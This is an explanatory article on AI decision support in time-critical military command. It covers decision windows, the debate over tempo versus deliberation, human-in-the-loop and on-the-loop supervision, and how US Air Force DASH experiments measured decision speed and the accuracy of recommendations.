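# Speed and deliberation in AI decision support for time-critical military command

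## What is AI decision support in military command?

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person formally makes. Armed forces use such software to search surveillance data for targets, judge which threats are most urgent, draft plans and match weapons to targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees. Developers now mostly train the software on data, and vendors also offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drafting briefings and reports. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command (the top-level headquarters that run American operations) held licences for one decision support system, the Maven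 Smart System.

AI decision support serves command and control, meaning the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces. A commander has the authority to give orders but rarely works them out alone. Staff officers collect reports, keep track of friendly and enemy units, write plans and turn the commander's decisions into instructions. Radios and data links carry those instructions to ships, aircraft and ground units. AI decision support takes over or speeds up parts of the staff's work.

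Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide AI decision support into three functions. Software can describe a situation, such as by flagging the one radar contact that matters, predict where enemy troops will move, or recommend an action or a target. A given system may do any or all of these. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define decision support more broadly, to include letting users build their own displays, sharing the system's picture of the situation with other headquarters, connecting directly to existing combat systems, and automating the steps that carry out a decision. Maven, for example, sends the target data and the firing order to an artillery unit once a person approves a target.

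### Advice and autonomous weapons

Whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected and time the shot.

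The use of artificial intelligence (AI) does not distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that air defence systems can be autonomous weapons even though they generally run on simple rules, while software that uses far more AI is still decision support as long as a person decides. The two differ in how an error leads to harm. Blanchard and Bruun note that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons also operate during a mission, whereas decision support can help draw up target lists beforehand and assess the damage afterwards.

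The same machine can support an operator's decision or make the decision itself. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as decision support depends more on its settings, the rules of engagement (the orders that say when a unit may use force) and the command arrangements than on its hardware.

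*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises the deeper objection that such software shapes the choice before the person considers it. Blanchard and Bruun partly agree, since a system that ranks targets affects which ones its user looks at. The definition still holds because the person can refuse, but their approval of a strike is weak evidence of how much human judgement went into it.

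### The decision cycle and the kill chain

Military writers usually describe decisions with the OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd proposed. Suppose a warship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship.

- **Observe.** The radar measures the aircraft's position, height and speed. Other receivers listen for a transponder, the device with which an aircraft broadcasts its identity, and for emissions from a military radar.
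- **Orient.** The crew works out what the measurements mean. The aircraft could be an airliner off its route, a patrol aircraft taking a look, or an attacker. Air routes, recent intelligence and the aircraft's behaviour all bear on the answer.
- **Decide.** The captain can send a radio warning, ask for a fighter to inspect the aircraft, turn the ship, jam the aircraft's radar, fire a missile, or wait.
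- **Act.** The crew carries out the choice and watches the result, which starts the cycle again. If the aircraft turns away after a radio warning, the crew has learned something about the pilot's intentions that no sensor could have measured.

The kill chain is narrower than the OODA loop and covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The American joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60*, lists these steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For the ship, finding means noticing the contact and recognising that it could be a threat. Fixing means establishing where and what it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the "target" step, the crew confirms the contact's identity, checks the rules of engagement and the danger to anyone nearby, chooses a weapon and obtains approval. Engaging means firing, and assessing means checking whether the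 shot hit. The OODA loop also covers the decision to leave the aircraft alone. If the contact turns out to be an airliner, the kill chain should end, but the crew goes on observing.

AI can enter at several points along the way:

| Point of entry | Part of the cycle | What software can do for the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Observe | Pick a faint radar return out of the clutter from waves and weather |
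| Fusion | Observe, orient | Merge radar, transponder and intelligence reports into one track with a probable identity |
| Threat ranking | Orient | Place the aircraft above or below other contacts by speed, heading, distance and likely type |
| Options | Decide | List possible responses with their likely consequences |
| Choice of weapon | Decide | Match the missiles and guns on board to the target's range and speed |

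A single display can cover several rows. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a tactical air defender whose system reports airborne objects that might be threats, along with the friendly units able to intercept them. The rows also depend on one another. If the fusion software labels an airliner as a bomber, the ranking, the options and the weapon match may each be done correctly but for the wrong kind of aircraft.

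The software's predictions are also not equally trustworthy. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Where the aircraft will be in thirty seconds is largely a matter of physics, but the captain's decision may depend mostly on whether its pilot means to attack, which is a prediction about a person.

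### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The ship's crew has to respond to something that has just appeared, which is not the case in much military targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners have time to include in a plan, and dynamic targeting deals with those that emerge too late. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes the two by the time available and warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. A bridge, for example, can be a dynamic target if its importance becomes clear too late to include it in the plan.

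The deliberate process for planning air strikes is slow by design. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, American doctrine allows 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Planners spend the first twelve hours turning the guidance into objectives. They then develop and rank targets, match weapons and aircraft to each one, and arrange crews, escorts and refuelling, in overlapping stages. They spend six hours writing the detailed orders, which they issue twelve hours before the first missions. Dynamic targeting bypasses this process, but commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

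Some cases fall between the two. Dozens of targets that planners already know about can suddenly become urgent, and the commander wants to hit them within a day or two. There are too many for the aircraft on call, and they come too late for the normal plan. *Beyond Targeting* draws on one author's first-hand account of how this problem repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, the American commander in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. "Time-critical" can therefore describe a captain with seconds to decide or a headquarters with one day for a three-day job, and a tool that is far too slow for the captain may be quick enough for the headquarters.

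### What a staff does with courses of action

When time allows, a staff writes several courses of action, each a candidate plan for the task with forces, timing and route. Suppose the task is to bring a convoy through a strait within range of enemy missiles. One course of action might be to send the ships through at night under fighter cover. Another might be to strike the missile launchers first, and a third might be to take a longer route out of range. The plans should differ in substance, and each has to be feasible with the forces and supplies at hand.

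The staff then tests each plan against an enemy who reacts, which is called wargaming. One officer usually argues the enemy's side, for example by working out what the missile crews will do if the escorts leave port at dusk. Much of the value of the process lies in this step, which can show that a plan that looked good on the map needs more fuel than is available. The staff records the results in a synchronisation matrix, a table that shows what every unit does in each period. The staff then compares the plans on criteria such as risk, speed and expected losses, and recommends one. The commander can accept it, change it or ask the staff for more work.

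Attempts to automate this work began long before chatbots. In a commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins and Alexander Kott, who both worked on such technology for the US Army, wrote that more than thirty years of American efforts had met with relatively little success. One system from the late 1990s generated synchronisation matrices from sketches of a course of action. The tools the Army had developed by the time of the commentary mainly gathered and displayed information or helped staff officers work together. Hawkins and Kott nevertheless expected AI to recommend courses of action and produce revised orders "in seconds if needed".

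### Two designs for two questions

Fast sensemaking from sensor fusion automates the early part of the cycle. Sensemaking is working out what a situation is, as distinct from choosing what to do about it, and sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors and databases into one estimate of what is where. The software first determines which reports concern the same object, then merges them, giving more weight to the more reliable source for each property. Radar, for example, measures distance well but provides little information about identity, while a transponder transmits an identity that a hostile pilot could fake. The software displays the result as a track on a screen, often with a label and a suggested response, and updates it as new data arrive. Palantir's MetaConstellation is a commercial example. Wood and colleagues describe it as drawing on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors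 and social media posts, and the company says it can alert operators when conditions they have set are met.

Deliberative multi-agent reasoning is closer to the staff's wargame. Several AI agents, typically language models with separate roles, propose, criticise and compare options before the system gives a recommendation. For the convoy, one agent might draft a plan, another might argue how the enemy would respond, and a third might check the fuel. The first agent then revises the plan, and the round can repeat. Each round adds delay because the critics must wait for a draft. The delay comes from these rounds, not from using agents as such. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on an agent-based product promoted for its speed.

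Fusion mainly helps commanders understand what is happening, while deliberation helps them decide what to do. A captain who cannot tell a bomber from an airliner gains little from a careful comparison of missiles, and a headquarters with a perfect map of the strait still has to choose how to send the convoy through. To that extent the designs complement each other, and a force could use both. They compete when both need the same limited time, or when a fusion system also recommends an action, giving a quick answer to the question that the agents would have debated.

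### Human in the loop and human on the loop

Both designs leave open how closely a person supervises the result. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so an officer on the ship has to authorise the missile launch. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead unless the person watching intervenes, so the officer has to stop the launch. This difference matters a great deal when the officer is busy or unsure, because an officer on the loop who does nothing allows the launch.

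The terms are most familiar from the debate about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while an operator can override them. Commanders can also apply the terms to separate steps of one process. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) associates in-the-loop approval with legal clarity and control over escalation, and on-the-loop supervision with tempo. Annett wants commanders to switch between the two as the pace and risk change.

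The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg obtained the text. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, a human operator initiates every action under the existing procedures, while the revision foresees systems in which AI starts some steps under a person's supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. An officer could then supervise software as it opens a file on a possible target (on the loop) and still decide whether to approve the strike (in the loop).

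## How much time do commanders have, and who sets the deadline?

An officer can approve or stop an action only in the time that the other steps leave over. That remainder is the decision window, and for an approaching missile it comes from a subtraction:

*decision window = distance ÷ speed − detection time − communication time − time to act*

The time until impact is the missile's distance when it first comes into a sensor's view, divided by its speed. Detection time is how long it takes the radar and its crew to recognise and track the missile. Communication time covers the report to whoever decides and the order back. Time to act runs from the order until the defence takes effect, including the flight of the ship's interceptor.

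A sea-skimming missile that crosses a ship's radar horizon 27 km away at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, will hit in 90 seconds. If the other three steps take a total of 30 seconds, the captain has 60 seconds to decide. A missile at 600 metres per second arrives in 45 seconds, which leaves the captain 15. At 900 metres per second it arrives in 30 seconds, which leaves no time to decide. Doubling the speed from 300 to 600 metres per second cuts the captain's decision time by three quarters because the other steps still take 30 seconds.

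By the same figures, faster software could give this captain at most 30 more seconds, even if it cut the other steps to nothing. A higher sensor can give far more. According to *Extending the Horizon*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a sensor ten feet off the ground can see a target flying at 300 feet from about 25 nautical miles away, and a sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet can see it from 144. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the shorter distance in 51 seconds and the longer one in almost five minutes.

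A real attack may leave less time than the formula gives. Ousborne's 1993 article *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* points out that attackers can time several missiles to arrive together, while a ship can guide only so many interceptors at once. Small missiles are also hard to pick out on radar against land. And a slow interceptor meets the missile so close to the ship that debris may still hit the ship.

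### From seconds to weeks

Ships defending themselves at close range have the shortest windows. According to a 2021 US Navy research solicitation on HigherGov, *Extending the Surveillance Horizon for Improved Ship Self-Defense Against Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, a ship can have as little as 10 seconds to respond between a low-flying hypersonic missile (one faster than five times the speed of sound) rising above the horizon and hitting the ship. A 2021 contract abstract of the same title on Inknowvation estimates that a radar aircraft could extend the warning to between 50 and 60 seconds.

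Navies therefore fit ships with guns and missiles that can fire without waiting for a person. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes the US Navy's last line of defence as built to respond automatically, faster than people can react. People choose beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode and what it may shoot at. Ousborne similarly recommended in 1993 that crews adapt the weapon system to the threat with rules set in advance, because they cannot react to each missile in real time. AI advice can help with those earlier choices, but nobody has time to read it during the attack.

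Ballistic missiles climb high above the horizon, so a ship can usually see them for longer. The Navy's solicitation gives destroyers and cruisers several minutes to detect, track and launch against one. The crew of the destroyer USS Carney had far less time in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at shipping. In Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024), the ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, puts the time "from start to finish" at nine to 20 seconds. He may have counted only the crew's part, and the Red Sea is narrow. Even so, a planner who assumes that ballistic missile defence always allows minutes could design the wrong tool for a ship like the Carney.

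Nuclear warning has the best-documented timetable. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out what would happen if Russia launched missiles at the United States and the president wanted to respond before they landed:

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rising missiles |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that this is an attack |
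| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and launch the land-based missiles |
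| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

After a briefing of about one minute, the president has seven minutes, out of almost thirty, to decide. Confirmation from the ground radars may take until minute 15, so a president who decides quickly may do so on satellite data alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives a similar figure of less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

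The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, which the warning crews and the president have to share. This looks more generous because it subtracts only the time needed to launch (two minutes for land-based missiles, 12 for those on submarines) from a flight of up to half an hour. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* adds that missiles from submarines close to the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes. On Blair's timetable, the president would still be deliberating when they landed.

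Outside missile defence, the windows are longer and less exact. In dynamic targeting, the window depends mainly on how long the target stays in place. Commanders may have minutes to strike a truck that fires a missile and drives off, or hours to strike a headquarters that takes time to pack up. A small unit planning its next move usually has hours, and AGAMOTTO, a planning system built from several AI agents, works within a six-hour limit. Campaign planning takes days or weeks, with the 72-hour air strike process at the short end of that range.

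### Inherent and induced scarcity

Some of these deadlines come from outside the force, and others are created by the force itself. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call the scarcity of time "inherent" when the situation imposes it, as a missile's flight does, and "induced" when superiors press people to keep pace with a machine's output.

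Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's alleged use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked. The Carney's crew had about that long at best, but they had a missile coming towards them. Because the sources are unnamed, their accounts cannot establish how typical the 20 seconds were, but they show how a force could end up giving office staff as little time as a ship's captain has under missile attack.

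When scarcity is induced, the time available for each target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. Ten officers who each work eight hours on a list of 100 targets have 48 minutes per target. If the software produces 1,000 targets and the commander wants them all, the officers have less than five minutes for each. The commander can restore the time by adding officers or accepting fewer targets, though given the pace of strikes in the 2026 Iran campaign, it is unclear whether anyone did either. Neither remedy would help a captain facing a missile, because the missile's arrival sets the deadline.

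Sorted by who or what sets the deadline, the cases look like this:

| Situation | Typical window | What sets the deadline | Kind of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence | Seconds, sometimes none for a person | The horizon and the missile's speed | Inherent |
| Ballistic missile defence at sea | Several minutes in the Navy's solicitation; 9–20 seconds for the Carney | The missile's flight | Inherent |
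| Nuclear warning | About 7 minutes (Blair); under 10 (Congressional Research Service) | The missiles' flight, and the wish to be able to launch before they land | Mostly inherent, partly induced |
| Dynamic targeting | Minutes to hours | How long the target stays, or how many strikes the commander wants | Either |
| Small-unit planning | Hours | The enemy's movements, or a superior's timetable | Either |
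| Campaign planning | Days or weeks | The force's own planning cycle, unless the enemy attacks first | Mostly induced |

Amoroso and colleagues treat nuclear warning as their main case of inherent scarcity, but part of that deadline is a policy, because the president is not physically forced to respond before the warheads land. On Blair's timetable, American submarines start launching 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already exploded in the United States. The early deadline exists because an attack could destroy the land-based missiles, bombers and command links, which the Arms Control Association considers acutely vulnerable. A president willing to lose some of them and retaliate from the sea would have longer to think, provided orders could still reach the submarines.

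In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) distinguish decisions that must be made within minutes from those that allow hours or a few days, such as how to respond to a nuclear strike on an ally. They propose easing the time pressure with better warning, better-prepared advisers and forces more likely to survive an attack, which would make waiting less risky. They advise keeping the option of a prompt launch because they think it makes an enemy's planning harder and an attack less likely. Their conclusions are based on interviews with 33 experts, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and they acknowledge that many are subjective.

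Some analysts outside government reject that advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, they fear that time pressure could lead to an accidental nuclear war, and they point out that the United States has received false warnings of attack several times. No nuclear attack on the country has ever followed a warning, so a president has no real warning to compare a new one with.

AI could in principle give the president more time by recognising a launch sooner, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt that much of that time would be left after checking the warning. Even a very accurate system may occasionally report an attack that is not happening, and when the response could be nuclear, someone has to check. If the software saves two minutes and the check takes two minutes, the president gains no time. The check could take longer if people find the software's reasoning hard to follow. The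 argument is weaker where officers already have to check the older system's alarms, because then only the additional checking reduces the time AI saves.

Even a deadline that looks purely physical may result from an earlier choice. Ousborne notes that operating close to a hostile shore cuts a ship's warning time. The captain cannot change this once the missile is in the air, but the commander who sent the ship there could have kept it further out.

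### The case for tempo

A force can also impose time pressure on its enemy, and this is the main military argument for speed. In briefing charts that Richards (2017) reproduces in *The Essence of Strategy*, John Boyd advised operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, getting inside their OODA cycle. The idea is that the faster side changes the situation before the slower side has understood it, so the slower side responds to conditions that no longer exist. The slower side then faces a situation its plan did not foresee, and after several rounds its commanders become confused and stop trusting their picture of events.

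Suppose a missile launcher moves every 20 minutes, and the force hunting it needs 30 minutes to hit it after spotting it. Every strike will arrive after the launcher has left. By cutting that time to 15 minutes, the force can hit a launcher that it spots within five minutes of its arrival. The launcher's crew can respond by moving every ten minutes, but that leaves less time to aim and fire, so the threat of a strike limits the crew even if no strike comes.

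Boyd drew the idea from American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s over Korea, the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976 and the German invasion of France in 1940. Richards's slides list 12 successful blitzkrieg campaigns and five failures. This evidence for speed is suggestive at best, because the successful armies also had surprise, deception and good communications, and the list cannot show how much of their success came from tempo. Some of the failures, such as the German one in Russia in the winter of 1941–42, came from an army that had won other campaigns with much the same methods.

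Officials now call the aim "decision advantage", which roughly means making better decisions sooner than the opponent. Amoroso and colleagues report that fear of falling behind in fast decision-making already influences the strategic doctrine of the leading military powers. If one side's software produces a usable plan in minutes, plans that the other side's staff make by hand may be out of date by the time they are finished.

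### Objections and replies

Students of Boyd often complain that others have reduced his theory to a race. Grant Hammond does so in the foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), noting that Boyd valued variety, harmony and initiative as well as rapidity. A passage on Boyd in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) puts relative tempo and changes of rhythm above absolute speed, partly because a force that always moves at the same pace is easy to predict. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* calls orientation by far the most important part of the OODA loop. In its invented example, force B cycles faster than force A, but A can follow how B understands the situation and B cannot follow how A does. A therefore controls the pace while B hurries to respond.

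Boyd's own charts do recommend a faster tempo, so later readers did not invent the emphasis on speed. But the objection matters when choosing software. A tool that helps a commander understand the situation sooner is useful on either reading of Boyd. One that only shortens the step from recommendation to order is useful if speed alone wins, but may do harm if the commander has misunderstood the situation.

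Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) extend Boyd in this direction in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. They argue that advantage will come less from speeding up single decision cycles than from keeping a headquarters' understanding current as events unfold. Machines would observe and interpret continuously within limits that people set, and a person would still make the decision. The paper is about cognitive warfare, the contest over what people believe and how they behave, in which the situation keeps changing while a staff deliberates. The proposal also fits an air defence picture reasonably well, but it is an argument about how command should work, and they do not test it.

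The time a force needs to act also limits how much a faster decision can help. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach a target and the decision takes ten, cutting the decision to one minute shortens the total from 50 minutes to 41. That would still be far too slow in the hunt for the launcher, and moving the aircraft closer would help more than any improvement to the staff's software.

Another objection is that making a wrong decision faster gains nothing. If the warship's crew has mistaken an airliner for a bomber, firing 20 seconds sooner only leaves 20 fewer seconds for somebody to notice the mistake. Defenders of tempo can answer that a correct decision after impact is equally worthless, and that a quick cycle allows quick correction. The second answer holds for actions the captain can reverse, such as a radio warning or a change of course, but not for a missile launch. How much error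 a commander should accept in return for speed therefore depends on whether the action can be reversed, as well as on how much time is available.

Relying on software for speed may also weaken the judgement that fast decisions require. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders learn to grasp a confused situation at a glance by repeatedly making their own judgements, and that deferring to software erodes this ability. Robertson's account of the Carney, which credits the crew's performance to training and describes its reactions as instinctive, supports the claim about practice. But the crew was also using highly automated systems, so the case does not suggest that automation and practised judgement are incompatible.

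The most serious worry is that both sides speed up and neither gains an advantage. Suppose two forces each need 20 minutes to spot a target and strike it. One cuts this to ten minutes, so the other's units have half as long to notice the danger and move. The second force then buys similar software and also cuts its time to ten. Neither force is now faster than the other, but both staffs have ten minutes less to discover that a target is a school or that a warning is false. Amoroso and colleagues see this competition as a cause of shrinking deliberation time, and want states to restrain it by treaty or, failing that, through their own doctrine and manuals.

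A force that slows down alone still takes a risk, because its opponent can act faster. Chambers and colleagues argue that an enemy that expects the United States to respond slowly may be more tempted to use a nuclear weapon and present the result as settled. Their proposed remedies may partly avoid this risk, because better warning and forces that can survive a first strike give a state more time to decide without leaving others less. Software that speeds up detection can do the same, as long as the commander spends the time saved on deciding instead of striking sooner.

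## How is decision speed measured, and what have tests found?

Software saves a commander time only if it shortens the whole decision, and many published speed figures cover only part of it. Suppose a drone spots a missile launcher, and an air battle manager, who directs aircraft from a control centre, asks software for ways to strike it. The software produces ten options in eight seconds. The battle manager spends two minutes on each of the first three, rejecting two and accepting the third just over six minutes after asking. An aircraft hits the launcher 50 minutes after the drone spotted it. The developer can truthfully report a speed of eight seconds, even though the battle manager took six minutes to choose an option and the launcher's crew had 50 minutes to drive away.

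| Measure | In the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Latency of one recommendation | 8 seconds | Whether the answer works, and how long a person needs to find out |
| Time to the first viable option | Just over 6 minutes | Whether a better option stood further down the list, and the time to carry it out |
| Options per hour | 4,500, at ten every 8 seconds | How many of them work, differ from one another or ever get read |
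| End-to-end kill-chain time | 50 minutes, plus the damage assessment | Whether the target was the right one, and which step caused the delay |
| Targets per day | One | Whether the targets were correct and worth striking, and how much attention each received |
| Staff needed | One person at the screen | The people who prepare the data, maintain the software and take over if it fails |

Strictly speaking, latency is the time until the user has a usable answer, but developers often measure only the time until the first answer appears, usable or not. In the example, the difference is six minutes.

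Options per hour and targets per day measure volume, which can rise without any single decision getting faster. If ten officers each take an hour to write a plan, adding ten more doubles the number of plans per hour, but each plan still takes an hour. Volume may matter more to a headquarters with dozens of urgent targets, while the captain of a ship under missile attack needs one answer quickly. Staff numbers, the subject of the best-known claim from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, measure labor, and a smaller staff can be faster, slower, or equally fast with more work per person.

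None of these measures accounts for whether the decision was right. In-force accuracy, the share of time during which the decision being applied is correct, combines speed and correctness, but the tests below did not report it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists decision quality and decision timeliness as separate criteria, and defines a timely decision as one made within the required time frame. If a commander has ten minutes, an answer after eight seconds and an answer after eight minutes are both on time. The faster answer is more useful only if someone uses the extra minutes, for example to check it.

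### How the Air Force runs its experiments

Much of the public evidence on speed comes from a US Air Force test series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It is based on a command-and-control model that the Air Force developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model splits the work into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management. Each decision informs the next. Battle managers first decide whether an object should become a target, then which weapon suits it, then what else the operation needs.

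A DASH event normally covers one of the 13 decisions and lasts two weeks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with the tools they use at their home bases, which provides a baseline, while software developers watch. The developers then write a tool for that decision and test it in practice runs, where battle managers tell them what to change. At the end, the battle managers work through similar scenarios with the finished tools.

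The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) asks how many opportunities for a decision the team of people and software recognises or misses, how quickly and accurately it decides, and how confident the operator is in the result. The solicitation for the second event, on BidNet Direct, repeats these questions. The public results mostly cover speed and volume, with some figures on accuracy and only anecdotes about confidence.

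Testing one decision at a time makes a tool's contribution easier to see, but it provides limited evidence about the speed of the whole kill chain. If all 13 decisions took equally long, reducing the time for one to zero would shorten the chain by less than 8%. Some decisions take much longer than others, so the saving could be larger or smaller. Speeding up one step can also shift the delay to another. If software matches weapons to targets in seconds and one officer approves the matches, they pile up waiting for approval.

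The Air Force runs fuller scenarios in a separate series called Capstone. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that one Capstone experiment included a dynamic targeting mission with joint and coalition forces.

### DASH-1, April 2025

The first event dealt with what the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity", which means working out what a force could and should do about something it has found. The force might, for example, strike an enemy vehicle, send a drone to investigate a radar contact or refuel a friendly aircraft. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for American and Canadian battle managers.

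*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official press release, reports that people working with the software took, on average, a seventh as long to make decisions as they had without it. It also reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did on their own and generated three times as many valid solutions. It describes the software's errors as "on par with human error" but gives no error rate for either.

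The seven-fold figure is the most useful because it measures how fast people and software work together. The other two describe what the software produced, which press coverage confused with what people could do. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems people could address. The software's output doesn't show this, because a person may not have time to act on every answer the software gives.

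Another problem is that the battle managers did the baseline first and used the tools afterwards, in scenarios that were similar but not identical. By then they had had more than a week of practice with this kind of problem, part of it spent explaining the problem to programmers, which is itself good training. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster in a week, but it could account for part of the gain. The Air Force could separate the effect of practice from that of the tools by having a second group repeat the scenarios without the tools, or by letting half the crews use the tools first.

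### DASH-2, July 2025

The second event dealt with matching weapons to targets. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a task might need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them, and that finding them all is slow. Six companies and a military team each built a tool to rank the possible matches.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the experiments, gave reporters the figures that became best known. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Other officials gave different figures for the same event, and the size of the speed-up depends on which ones a reader uses:

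- **120-fold.** Sixteen minutes is 960 seconds, and 960 divided by eight is 120. This compares the waiting time for one set of options, whatever the number in the set.
- **400-fold.** Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared options per unit of time. The software produced 1.25 a second and the people one every 5.3 minutes.
- **Sixteen-fold.** Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave this figure for how much faster the machines made recommendations, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Ohlund did not explain the calculation.

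The volume figures vary as much. General Claude's comparison of ten options against three is a little over a threefold increase, but Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports 30 times as many. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. These figures could all be correct if they describe different tools or runs, but then a reader cannot combine the best speed with the best volume as if one tool had achieved both at once.

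The accounts of accuracy also seem to conflict. Henley's release describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Days later, General Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

Both statements can be true because the release compares the software with people, while General Claude was talking about whether the options would work. If 30% of options fail whoever writes them, a human team's three options would include about one bad one, and the software's ten would include about three. The software would be as accurate as the people, but someone would have to find three bad plans instead of one. A 30% failure rate is plausible, since Ohlund said about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid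 and changing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The Air Force gave no rate for the people, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did badly.

Software and people can also make different kinds of mistakes, even when they make the same number. General Claude gave the example of software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day, when the sensor might not detect the target. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron that hosts the tests, had told DefenseScoop that some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data. A person would have considered the weather without being told. But several battle managers said they knew little about the Army, Navy and space systems in the scenario, and one of them automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft for a job that a satellite might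 have done at less risk.

If missing data caused the infrared error, programmers could probably fix it by supplying the data, which makes the error less worrying than software inventing facts. But the user still has to notice the error, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this one are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

### What checking does to the speed-up

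The 120-fold and 400-fold figures stop when the options appear. If a person has to check them, the total is:

*total time = time to generate + number of options checked × time to check one*

The public accounts of DASH-2 do not give the time battle managers needed to check each option, so suppose it was two minutes. That would be enough to look at the range, fuel, weather and rules of engagement, but not much else.

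| What the battle manager does | Total time | Compared with 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an option unchecked | 8 seconds | 120 times faster |
| Checks down the list and stops at the first viable option, if 70% are viable | About 3 minutes on average | About 5 times faster |
| Checks three options | 6 minutes 8 seconds | 2.6 times faster |
| Checks seven options | 14 minutes 8 seconds | 1.1 times faster |
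| Checks all ten | 20 minutes 8 seconds | Slower |

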